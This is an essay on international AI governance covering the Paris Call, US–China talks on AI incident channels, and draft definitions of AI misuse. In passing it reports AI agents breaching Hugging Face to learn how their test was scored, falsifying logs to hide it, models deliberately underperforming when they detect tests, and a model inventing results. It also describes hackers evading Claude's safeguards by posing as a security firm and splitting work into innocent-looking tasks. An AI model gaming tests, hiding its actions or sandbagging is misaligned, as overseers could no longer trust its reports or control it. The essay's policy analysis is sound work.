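Four civil society groups also signed the Paris Call: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri. France was the only government signatory that had not signed the September statement. Fifteen of the 20 countries that backed that statement, including Germany and Singapore, did not sign the Paris Call. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House commitment and the Paris Call. Both texts remained open in practice to more signatories, so the lists may grow.

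Global News includes Japan among the endorsers, but Canada's published list does not. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi took part in the meeting and favoured more exchanges on risk assessment, but stressed that states could choose different ways to oversee models. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham also took part. Libnanews adds that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that he had nothing against the contents, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work", because voluntary standards had not worked before.

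### The American objection and the reply

On 22 September, the day after the leaders' statement, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). He had already posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His officials argue that the UN has no competence to govern AI, that regulation protects incumbents and slows useful work, and that an American slowdown would hand the lead to China. Vance said in Paris that rules on AI could become a way to censor speech, a worry similar to the West's objection to Russian and Chinese proposals on "information security".

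The argument about China is strongest against limits on how capable models may become and much weaker against rules on misuse. An American company doesn't fall behind a Chinese one by closing a ransomware gang's account or warning Canada about an attack. Checking customers costs money, and companies will refuse some legitimate requests. DNA suppliers face both problems too, yet in June the heads of several AI companies asked Congress to make those suppliers screen every order.

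Supporters of international rules reply that national measures can't contain the problem. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore said he signed because the risks cross borders, so the safeguards must too. Guterres warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that some of the companies agree, though a company that already tests its models thoroughly would gain from a rule that made its competitors do the same.

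Another reply is that other governments can act without Washington. In El Cronista's *UN*, a report on a conference of AI experts in New York, Nick Moës of The Future Society argues that rules in California and the European Union already make companies adapt their models worldwide. Training a frontier model costs so much that a company would rather meet the strictest standard than build a separate version for each market. This argument applies only to rules about how companies build and test models. A company can still offer different safeguards or features in different countries, or leave a market where the rules are too strict.

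Britain plans to try again through the G20, which it leads in 2027. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted G20 members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and that AI should be a force for good and stay "out of the hands of bad actors". Only the last is about misuse, and it is the vaguest. Britain's AI Security Institute was to publish proposed standards before the G20's meeting in Miami. The institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

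Burnham also disclosed that a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which had forced some services offline the week before, was "enabled using AI tools". Investigators had not established who was behind it. None of the texts above specifies which company or government Britain could have asked for help. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, China and Russia, so Burnham needs the agreement of three governments that signed neither the September statement nor the Paris Call.

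## US–China talks on AI misuse and incidents

The United States and China stayed out of the Call for Control and the Paris Call, but by then the two governments had begun discussing AI with each other. Their experts had started much earlier, in October 2019, when the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing opened a Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks that governments often know about. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds by June 2026 and three reports on AI terminology.

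### Where the experts' terms still differ

Experts who write a glossary together can discover early that they use the same word to mean different things. Xiao and colleagues say the dialogue and its reports have deepened mutual understanding, though they belong to the institute that helps run the dialogue. The glossary work was not binding on either government, and in September 2026 the two governments still used different names for the technology in their publications.

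Later essays by the Chinese participants show which words cause problems. In March 2026, CISS published six of these essays as *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the misuse of AI by non-state actors.

"Safety" and "security" are the hardest pair to translate, because Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan*, for both. When Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, describes how Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, she has to add the English names because the two are identical in Chinese. Elsewhere she translates "AI security" with a word that usually means "securitisation", or turning a subject into a matter of national security. She uses it for a political shift that she thinks has made cooperation harder, whereas an American official might use "AI security" to mean only keeping criminals away from dangerous models.

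The two sides also differ over the meaning of "non-state actor". Kyle Chan of Brookings uses the term for individuals, terrorist networks, criminal organisations and other malicious groups. Li Qiang, a Chinese military law scholar, defines it as broadly as possible in the CISS report, including companies, universities and charities. Under Li's definition, a promise to keep frontier models away from non-state actors would also cover the companies that develop those models, such as OpenAI and Alibaba.

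On "misuse", Xiao reports a continuing disagreement over whether to assess risk by intent or by the effect on the whole system. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July was an accident if judged by intent, but belongs with criminal hacking if judged by effect. Li's list of harms from misuse also includes attempts to split a country and to divide society. If a Tibetan exile group used a chatbot to translate leaflets calling for independence, a Chinese official could put this on Li's list, but an American official would call it free speech. The same disagreement has divided the UN cyber talks since they began.

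### Why both sides start with non-state actors

Criminals and terrorists threaten both countries, and neither government has to defend their actions. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, writes that the aim is to restrict non-state actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities without constraining either country's own AI development. Each government can therefore accept a rule on misuse that does not cover its own soldiers and spies, much as the 2015 pledge on commercial theft did not cover spying for the state.

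Confining the talks to non-state actors makes agreement easier but leaves out some of the most serious cases. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a largely automated intrusion and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. If that attribution is right, the talks would not cover the attack. They also would not cover an American intelligence agency using a model to break into a Chinese telephone company.

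State and non-state actors are also hard to tell apart. Qi Haotian of Peking University points out that models, data, people and cloud services move between the two. Li cites reports that many non-state groups joined the cyber operations on both sides of the war in Ukraine. If volunteers attack targets that a ministry suggests, but receive no pay or orders, the ministry can call them private criminals and the victim can call them agents of the state.

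### Three proposals and the objections to them

In January 2026, Brookings published essays by members of both delegations. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, proposes that the two countries should:

- coordinate safety guidelines for releasing models, including limits on what they will produce for cyber, chemical and biological uses;
- share limited information about people who try to misuse models, such as sample prompts, patterns of behaviour and the groups probably involved;
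- set up emergency channels for crises that may involve non-state actors.

The guidelines are meant to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which a criminal refused by an American chatbot turns to a Chinese one. But China's leading models are nearly all open-weight, so users could remove the limits. Zheng adds that criminals could turn to a third country, so he wants the two governments to take any agreement to the UN.

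The Chinese experts disagree about how strictly to control AI. Qi accepts guardrails on chemical and biological outputs as a first step, but opposes broad limits on the spread of AI because these could hold back poorer countries. In the CISS report, Sun Chenghao wants to put highly capable models under multilateral export controls and require cloud companies to check who is training large models on their machines. Lu Chuanying goes further and proposes a binding convention, similar to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, with minimum standards for reviewing open models.

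The United States and China have cooperated to a limited extent against terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, which gives them a precedent for sharing threat information. But Sun warns that major powers fear giving away sensitive data when they exchange intelligence. If an American company shared sample prompts, Chinese officials could learn which requests its filters catch and infer which they miss. The two sides would also have to agree on what misuse means before sharing names, or Beijing might ask for details of the exile group with the leaflets.

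An emergency channel would help if an attacker made an attack on one country look as though it came from the other. Chinese officials could ask Washington whether it was responsible before responding, though they would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, supports these ideas but doubts they will be enough. Laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than missile silos, and governments have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He thinks such measures will work only if the major powers act with shared purpose, and suggests that China and Taiwan need to find a way to coexist.

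A different objection is that the governments shouldn't seek norms yet. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with neither side making its own precautions conditional on the other's. China, for example, would not delay a useful safeguard to win a concession on computer chips. They think red lines might come later, once the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Without an agreed norm, though, a victim would have no rule to cite if the other government learned of an attack and did nothing.

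### Geneva, Lima and the protocol that only one side announced

At the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, American officials raised misuse by "China and others", while Beijing complained of American "restrictions and pressure", according to *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024). The talks did not concentrate on non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute part of the trouble to mismatched delegations, as Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The two governments did not hold another official AI dialogue for more than two years.

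Presidents Biden and Xi did make a joint statement of principle in Lima that November, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Zheng calls this largely symbolic, whereas Sun calls it a clear red line. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that the two governments each wanted the restraint for their own reasons and negotiated only when and where to announce it.

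The Lima wording also leaves open how much AI may influence the person in control. If software reports incoming missiles and recommends a counterattack, the president still makes the decision but may have only a few minutes to question the software. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He suggests breaking the process into steps and looking for risks in each.

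New talks became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it publicly. In May, Trump and Xi met in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

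The difference matters because of the words "get a hold of". Anyone can get hold of an open-weight model, so the protocol, read literally, would have required China to stop publishing its best models. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any such pressure as a way to hold back its industry. The demand would also be awkward because the Trump administration encourages American companies to publish open models.

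The dialogue then stalled. The governments disagreed about scope and timing and eventually folded the first round into trade talks, according to 최's *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*, a Korean report that relays the South China Morning Post. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held those talks in New York on 20 September. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's Hungarian report *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026). Chinese state media gave few details.

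### September in writing, November from memory

Xi visited Washington later that week, and on 26 September both governments announced a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese version, in which the leaders agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits". The White House described the results in similar terms. This is the firmest commitment the two countries have made on the subject, but "incidents" and "risks" could include misuse, accidents or both. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, mentioned misuse explicitly, saying the leaders had agreed to prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI" together, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*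 (2026).

Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) had advised both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The US Commerce Department nonetheless tightened China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*).

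The leaders talked for about an hour and also had trade, Iran and Taiwan to discuss. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. He also said their existing cooperation against telephone and online fraud had produced results and could go deeper. Xinhua's account does not mention the incident channel or military decisions.

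The claim about military decisions came from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved. A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but probably not the second, because one drone strike is not a major operation. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), published on 28 November, adds that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

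| Meeting | What both governments confirmed | What one side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Bessent: a protocol to keep models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Wang: joint prevention of misuse and abuse |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No new AI commitment in writing | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions |

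Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately. But because the understanding has no written text, a Chinese official could deny it without contradicting a document, and an American official who wanted to invoke it would have to choose between Bessent's two versions. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put something in writing.

### The dispute over "super intelligence"

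The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. In September the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's version of the outcome refers to the "China-US AI Dialogue", and in November Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence".

Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. VOA, which has adopted the administration's term, explains in one article that SI is "commonly known as artificial intelligence". The same article then uses the word in the researchers' sense, quoting Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, on a future superintelligence a thousand times smarter than humans.

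The ambiguity of "SI" could affect the incident channel. Suppose a gang uses a small, old model to send a million fraudulent messages to Chinese pensioners. This is an AI incident, and it is also an SI incident if SI is just another name for AI. But an American official who didn't want to discuss it could say that nothing resembling super intelligence was involved. The governments could avoid the problem by stating once that the two terms mean the same thing, which UN delegations never managed to do for "information security" and "cybersecurity".

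### What the incident channel still needs

Both governments have to decide what they would report, and experts who spoke to VOA suggested different events. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that closes a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Only the attacks are misuse, but staff at a hospital whose computers have failed can't tell whether the cause was an accident or an attack, so a useful channel would have to accept reports of both.

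The next decision is how serious an event must be. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute with links to China's main civilian intelligence service, has proposed a common vocabulary of risks with graded responses in place of fixed red lines. The scale below is invented to illustrate how this might work and borrows some examples from the VOA interviews.

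| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company blocks a customer who wants help attacking a foreign bank | Mention it at the next regular meeting |
| 2 | An agent enters a foreign government website but does no damage | Notify the other side within a day |
| 3 | An AI-enabled attack shuts down a hospital | Call at once and send technical evidence |
| 4 | An incident affects nuclear command systems | The leaders speak directly |

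With a scale like this, officials could respond to small incidents and practise before a large one. With a red line, they have no guidance until somebody crosses it, and then they are under pressure to retaliate. But a government would be tempted to grade its own incidents too low. It could also discuss levels of risk for years without accepting that attacking a hospital is forbidden. Xiao's suggestion of voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities would address that second weakness, and the lists could be combined with a scale.

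Even with an agreed scale, a government may prefer to keep quiet. If it considers only its own interests, it will warn its rival when

chance of being blamed × cost of retaliation > cost of disclosure

Governments will probably use the channel more readily for runaway agents than for ordinary misuse, because they are more likely to be blamed for the agents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that retaliation would do the United States 100 units of harm and a warning would do 5, because it reveals weaknesses in an American model. If an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese power station and there is a 20 per cent chance that Beijing will blame Washington, the expected harm from silence is 20, so Washington warns Beijing. If a criminal uses an American model to rob customers of a Chinese bank and the chance of blame is only 2 per cent, the expected harm from silence is 2, so Washington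 says nothing, although a warning might have saved the customers' money. For governments to report ordinary misuse more readily, each would have to expect useful warnings in return.

A government also can't report incidents it doesn't know about. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. China has part of such a system. According to Li, several Chinese laws require incident reporting, and in 2025 the country's internet regulator issued detailed rules for reporting and grading cybersecurity incidents. An attempt to get an AI model's help with a pathogen would not obviously count as a cybersecurity incident. The White House commitment of 29 September does not require companies to warn foreign governments.

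Finally, any communication channel would need staff. Triolo expects each side to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in an existing AI safety institute. Xiao would start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. She also describes an "expertise-authority gap": companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about frontier models, but only governments can manage a national crisis. 최 reports that the two sides have considered a standing body that would include researchers and industry as well as officials, which might narrow this gap.

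The contacts would need evidence to share as well as a way to reach each other. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network, an official in Washington would have to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered it. The official's word would not be enough, because a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it. The best evidence would be the company's records of what the agent was told and what it did, but the company might not want China to see them. The records may also be unreliable. Reuters reported, according to VOA, that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

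## Can states write a shared definition of AI misuse?

Chinese and American officials can't reliably report AI misuse to each other until they agree on what it is. "Deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm" sounds clear enough, but it leaves drafters with several decisions to make:

- **Whose use counts?** The definition might cover only criminals and terrorists, or soldiers, spies and AI companies as well.
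- **What must the user have intended?** A criminal who orders an agent to shut down a hospital means to do it. A security tester who lets an agent run unwatched may only be reckless, meaning that he knew the risk and took it anyway.
- **Which acts or harms does it cover?** If drafters list harms, such as deaths, they leave out attacks that fail. If they list acts, such as entering a network, they include testers whom the hospital hired, unless they add an exception.
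- **How much must the AI have contributed?** It might have planned the attack or only corrected the spelling in a ransom note.
- **Which systems are in scope?** The definition might cover all AI or only frontier models.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 shows how hard it is to specify the AI's contribution. Anthropic said that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm, and split the job into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

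If an AI does a share *s* of the work, and the hackers' own time is the only limit, each hour of their time goes this much further:

multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

The multiplier is 5 at 80 per cent and 10 at 90 per cent. The true figure was probably lower, because Claude sometimes overstated or invented its results. But a government could have got much the same result by hiring more hackers. A definition that requires the AI to give its user a new skill might therefore exclude this campaign, while one that counts extra scale would include it. California's 2025 law on frontier models has an even stricter definition. It counts a cyberattack towards "catastrophic risk" only if, among other conditions, the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and people approved the main steps of this campaign.

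A definition limited to frontier models could also exclude serious misuse of older ones. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* describes an attack on nine Mexican government agencies that compromised some 400 million records between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which by then was no longer OpenAI's best model.

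### What existing texts chose

Five existing texts handle these decisions differently. None bans misuse, so they are better evidence of what wording governments and experts can agree on than of what governments would agree to give up.

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The EU's code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies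 that does not include China's, issued the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024).

| Text | Whose use | Intent | Acts or harms | AI's contribution | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Anyone's | Malicious, as opposed to malfunction | Crime, manipulation, cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons | No minimum | General-purpose AI, mainly the most capable |
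| OECD | Anyone's | None needed | Injury, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of rights, harm to property, communities or the environment | Direct or indirect | Any AI system |
| EU code | Anyone's, but the duties fall on developers | None needed | Weapons, cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control, plus other serious risks | No minimum | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| TC260 | Anyone's, and agents acting by themselves | From mistaken to malicious | Very broad, including political content | No minimum | All AI, including robots |
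| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Not stated | "Accidentally or intentionally" | Not fixed | Not stated | "Advanced AI systems" |

Under the OECD definition, a criminal's attack on a hospital and a fault in the hospital's own software are both incidents. This breadth makes the definition useful for counting harm but poorly suited to setting rules of conduct. *Name it to tame it* reports that experts and officials needed more than 18 months of discussion to reach the OECD's definitions, although they forbid nothing. The OECD still lets each jurisdiction decide the definitions' scope.

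The EU code avoids the question of intent by placing the duty on the developer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A developer checking whether its model could help someone make a pathogen doesn't need to know whether that person would be a terrorist or a soldier. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that developers must then work out scenarios for how each risk could occur. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models, not to the systems that others build with them. The AI Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including spying by EU governments.

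The Chinese framework uses three words where English speakers often just say "misuse". *Wuyong* means using something wrongly, often by mistake, *lanyong* means abusing it, and *eyong* means using it maliciously. One of the framework's principles is to guard against *lanyong* and *eyong*, but that principle doesn't mention *wuyong*. Chinese officials' statements in English use different translations. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman on "the abuse and misuse of AI", while Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports an internet regulator's warning about "misuse and malicious use". If a translator rendered "misuse" as *wuyong* in a joint text, China might have promised to prevent honest mistakes. English drafters have a similar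 problem, since the safety institutes write of AI being misused "accidentally", which is impossible if misuse has to be deliberate.

### Computing power as a substitute

Governments can avoid some of these arguments by regulating something they can measure. Under EU law, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. California's law starts at 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb is

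operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where a token is a short piece of text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations. A developer can do this calculation before training begins, and rival engineers would get roughly the same answer, as they would with a missile's payload.

The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, with a wide margin of error. If that rate continues, then after *m* months

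operations needed = operations needed today ÷ 2^(*m*/8)

| Months from now | Operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 10²⁵ (California's threshold) |
| 8 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 16 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 24 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| 27 | just under 1 × 10²⁵ (the EU's threshold) |

In little more than two years, a developer could match a model that is now at California's threshold while staying below the EU's. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer. Neither threshold counts the computing power a model uses to answer users.

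The threshold is hard to update because governments would have to lower it as efficiency improves to keep covering models that could help someone make a weapon, but raise it as developers spend more to keep covering only the frontier. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, favours a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, combined with evidence of unusual capabilities and reviewed as algorithms improve. It says that South Korea and China both use figures near 10²⁶. A shared number would help governments decide which developers to watch, but it wouldn't define misuse, since training a large model isn't misuse and a criminal can do a lot of damage with a small one.

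### Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

Companies use thresholds based on what a model can do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" by identifying the main ways a model could lead to a severe harm, then the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. The April 2026 version has misuse levels for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Efficiency gains don't make these levels obsolete, because a model that can help someone make a weapon crosses the threshold however little computing went into it.

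But a capability threshold depends on the test. Suppose two companies both agree to add safeguards if a model succeeds at a hacking task at least half the time. The model has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding on each independent attempt. One company gives it a single attempt, so it scores 10 per cent and passes as safe. The other allows ten attempts and counts any success. The chance of at least one success is then

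1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ = 65 per cent

and the company has to add safeguards. Both companies have kept the same promise with the same model. The second test is closer to what a patient attacker would do, but the promise didn't mention the number of attempts.

Companies also test for different dangers. In 2025 Google added a threshold for manipulation, while OpenAI stopped testing its models for persuasion and manipulation before release, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. OpenAI said it would monitor for manipulation after release. Google could therefore delay a manipulative model while OpenAI released a similar one without first testing it for manipulation.

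Models can also make test results less reliable. Bengio and colleagues say models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities. TC260 describes the same problem, citing reports that some models deliberately did worse once they detected a test. Chinese and Western experts evidently agree on this technical weakness, but their governments may still not trust each other's results. The Chinese regulator quoted by Global Times accused unnamed countries of producing misleading test reports to discredit other countries' models. A shared threshold would need a shared test, run by testers both sides accept.

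### Testing four wordings on real events

A definition is easier to judge once somebody applies it to particular cases. Here are four possible wordings, from narrow to broad:

- **Non-state attacks:** a non-state actor deliberately uses AI to make a mass-casualty weapon or shut down an essential service.
- **Attacks by anyone:** a person, group or state deliberately uses AI to do either of those things.
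- **Deliberate harm:** a person, group or state deliberately uses AI to cause harm.
- **Harm of any origin:** the use or malfunction of AI causes harm, or plausibly could.

The 2025 espionage campaign is one test of a shared definition, and the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which no person had ordered, is another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the breach, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the agents' hacking test was scored.

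Governments rarely publish details of their own cyber operations, so the third test is a real attack, changed so that the hackers used a frontier model. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers, but Russia denied involvement. The fourth test is political persuasion. In 2024 OpenAI reported that covert influence operations linked to Russia, China and Iran had used its models to write posts and articles, though it saw little sign that they had reached many people. The table is based on the assumption that governments ran these operations.

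| Event | Non-state attacks | Attacks by anyone | Deliberate harm | Harm of any origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal shuts down a hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Government cuts off electricity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State-run political persuasion | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |

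The narrowest wording is the easiest for states to sign, but it excludes every case except the criminal in the hospital example. It would exclude the theft of Mexico's records, whoever was behind it, unless the attack also shut down a service. Wording that includes states would cover the power cut. It might not cover Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, because few people would call enriching uranium an essential service.

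Only the broadest wording covers the Hugging Face breach. Drafters could try to make the narrower wordings cover it by adding "or recklessly" after "deliberately". OpenAI could then reply that it had meant to isolate the agents, and the argument would be about how carefully a company must isolate agents it is training or testing for hacking. That argument would be worth having, but governments would need a standard for judging the precautions.

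The broadest wording, by contrast, covers too much. It includes faulty hospital software and self-driving car crashes, and no government can promise that accidents won't happen. It would be better to use two terms, "misuse" and "incident". Governments could agree not to commit misuse or knowingly let others commit it from their territory, and separately agree to report incidents, whether or not anyone intended them. TC260's framework already covers Hugging Face-style attacks both as unexpected model behavior and as a cybersecurity threat. An official can ask for help under the cybersecurity heading without first proving what caused the attack.

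Broad rules can also hinder defenders, because an analyst examining an attack may ask a model many of the same questions as the attacker. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the breach because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful.

### Weapons and essential services

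States look most likely to agree that help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons is misuse. In 2004 the Security Council, including China, Russia and the United States, adopted Resolution 1540, which already requires every state to refrain from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to pass laws against them. A norm on AI would extend that duty to help from AI, and could add radiological weapons, which the resolution leaves out. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the previous version of China's framework, from 2025, covered the misuse of AI for weapons. The EU code and the September White House commitment cover similar threats. GCSP says that almost no government disputes the danger of biological and chemical uplift.

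Drafters would still have to separate weapons work from research. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described researchers who had used Claude for questionable experiments on dangerous viruses, and said that some had tried to hide the purpose of their work. But a scientist preparing a vaccine might also study how a virus could become more dangerous. The definition could cover help that a developer knows or has good reason to suspect is for a weapon, and leave other risky experiments to laboratory rules.

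Attacks on essential services are the next best candidate, because China and the United States both fear them. China's minister of state security has warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber threaten Chinese infrastructure, and American agencies have been removing Chinese hackers from American infrastructure. In an interview with The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao named incident notification, uncontrollable agents and misuse by non-state or cyber actors as the most practical places to start. The UN norm on critical infrastructure has wording that all members have accepted, but each state decides which of its services are critical. A short common list for AI, such as hospitals, drinking water and civilian power supplies, would cover fewer targets, but every state would know which ones. Governments would probably still refuse to rule out attacking some power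 supplies in wartime, or spying on any of them in peacetime.

A shared definition could also include AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes commitments by advanced economies to act together against them. Few governments would defend such images, and prosecutors can identify them without deciding whether a political message is legitimate.

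### Political content and state espionage

GCSP also lists mass persuasion among "the four risks nobody disputes". Governments don't agree on which persuasion is wrong, though they may well agree that persuasion by their rivals is dangerous. The HK01 news report *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, from Hong Kong, summarises an article in which China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, lists six dangers from AI, starting with political security. He accuses hostile forces of using fake video, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and "harmful information". That phrase could include accurate reporting, as in the old UN argument over "information security".

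The gap is wider in the full Chinese framework. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, says the framework covers illegal information that threatens ideological security and "cognitive warfare" (roughly, attempts to influence how people think). The commentary argues that Americans mostly worry about AI escaping human control, while China also worries about it disrupting the order of the state and society. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, is more optimistic, telling CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that experts in the two countries "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. He is probably right about the experts, but the framing in a joint text would determine whether an exile's leaflet counts as misuse.

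Western governments and companies aren't united either. The EU code covers harmful manipulation, but the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks focused on weapons and loss of human oversight. Governments might eventually agree on a narrower rule against impersonation, such as faking an official's voice to announce a false evacuation, which wouldn't require anyone to judge an opinion.

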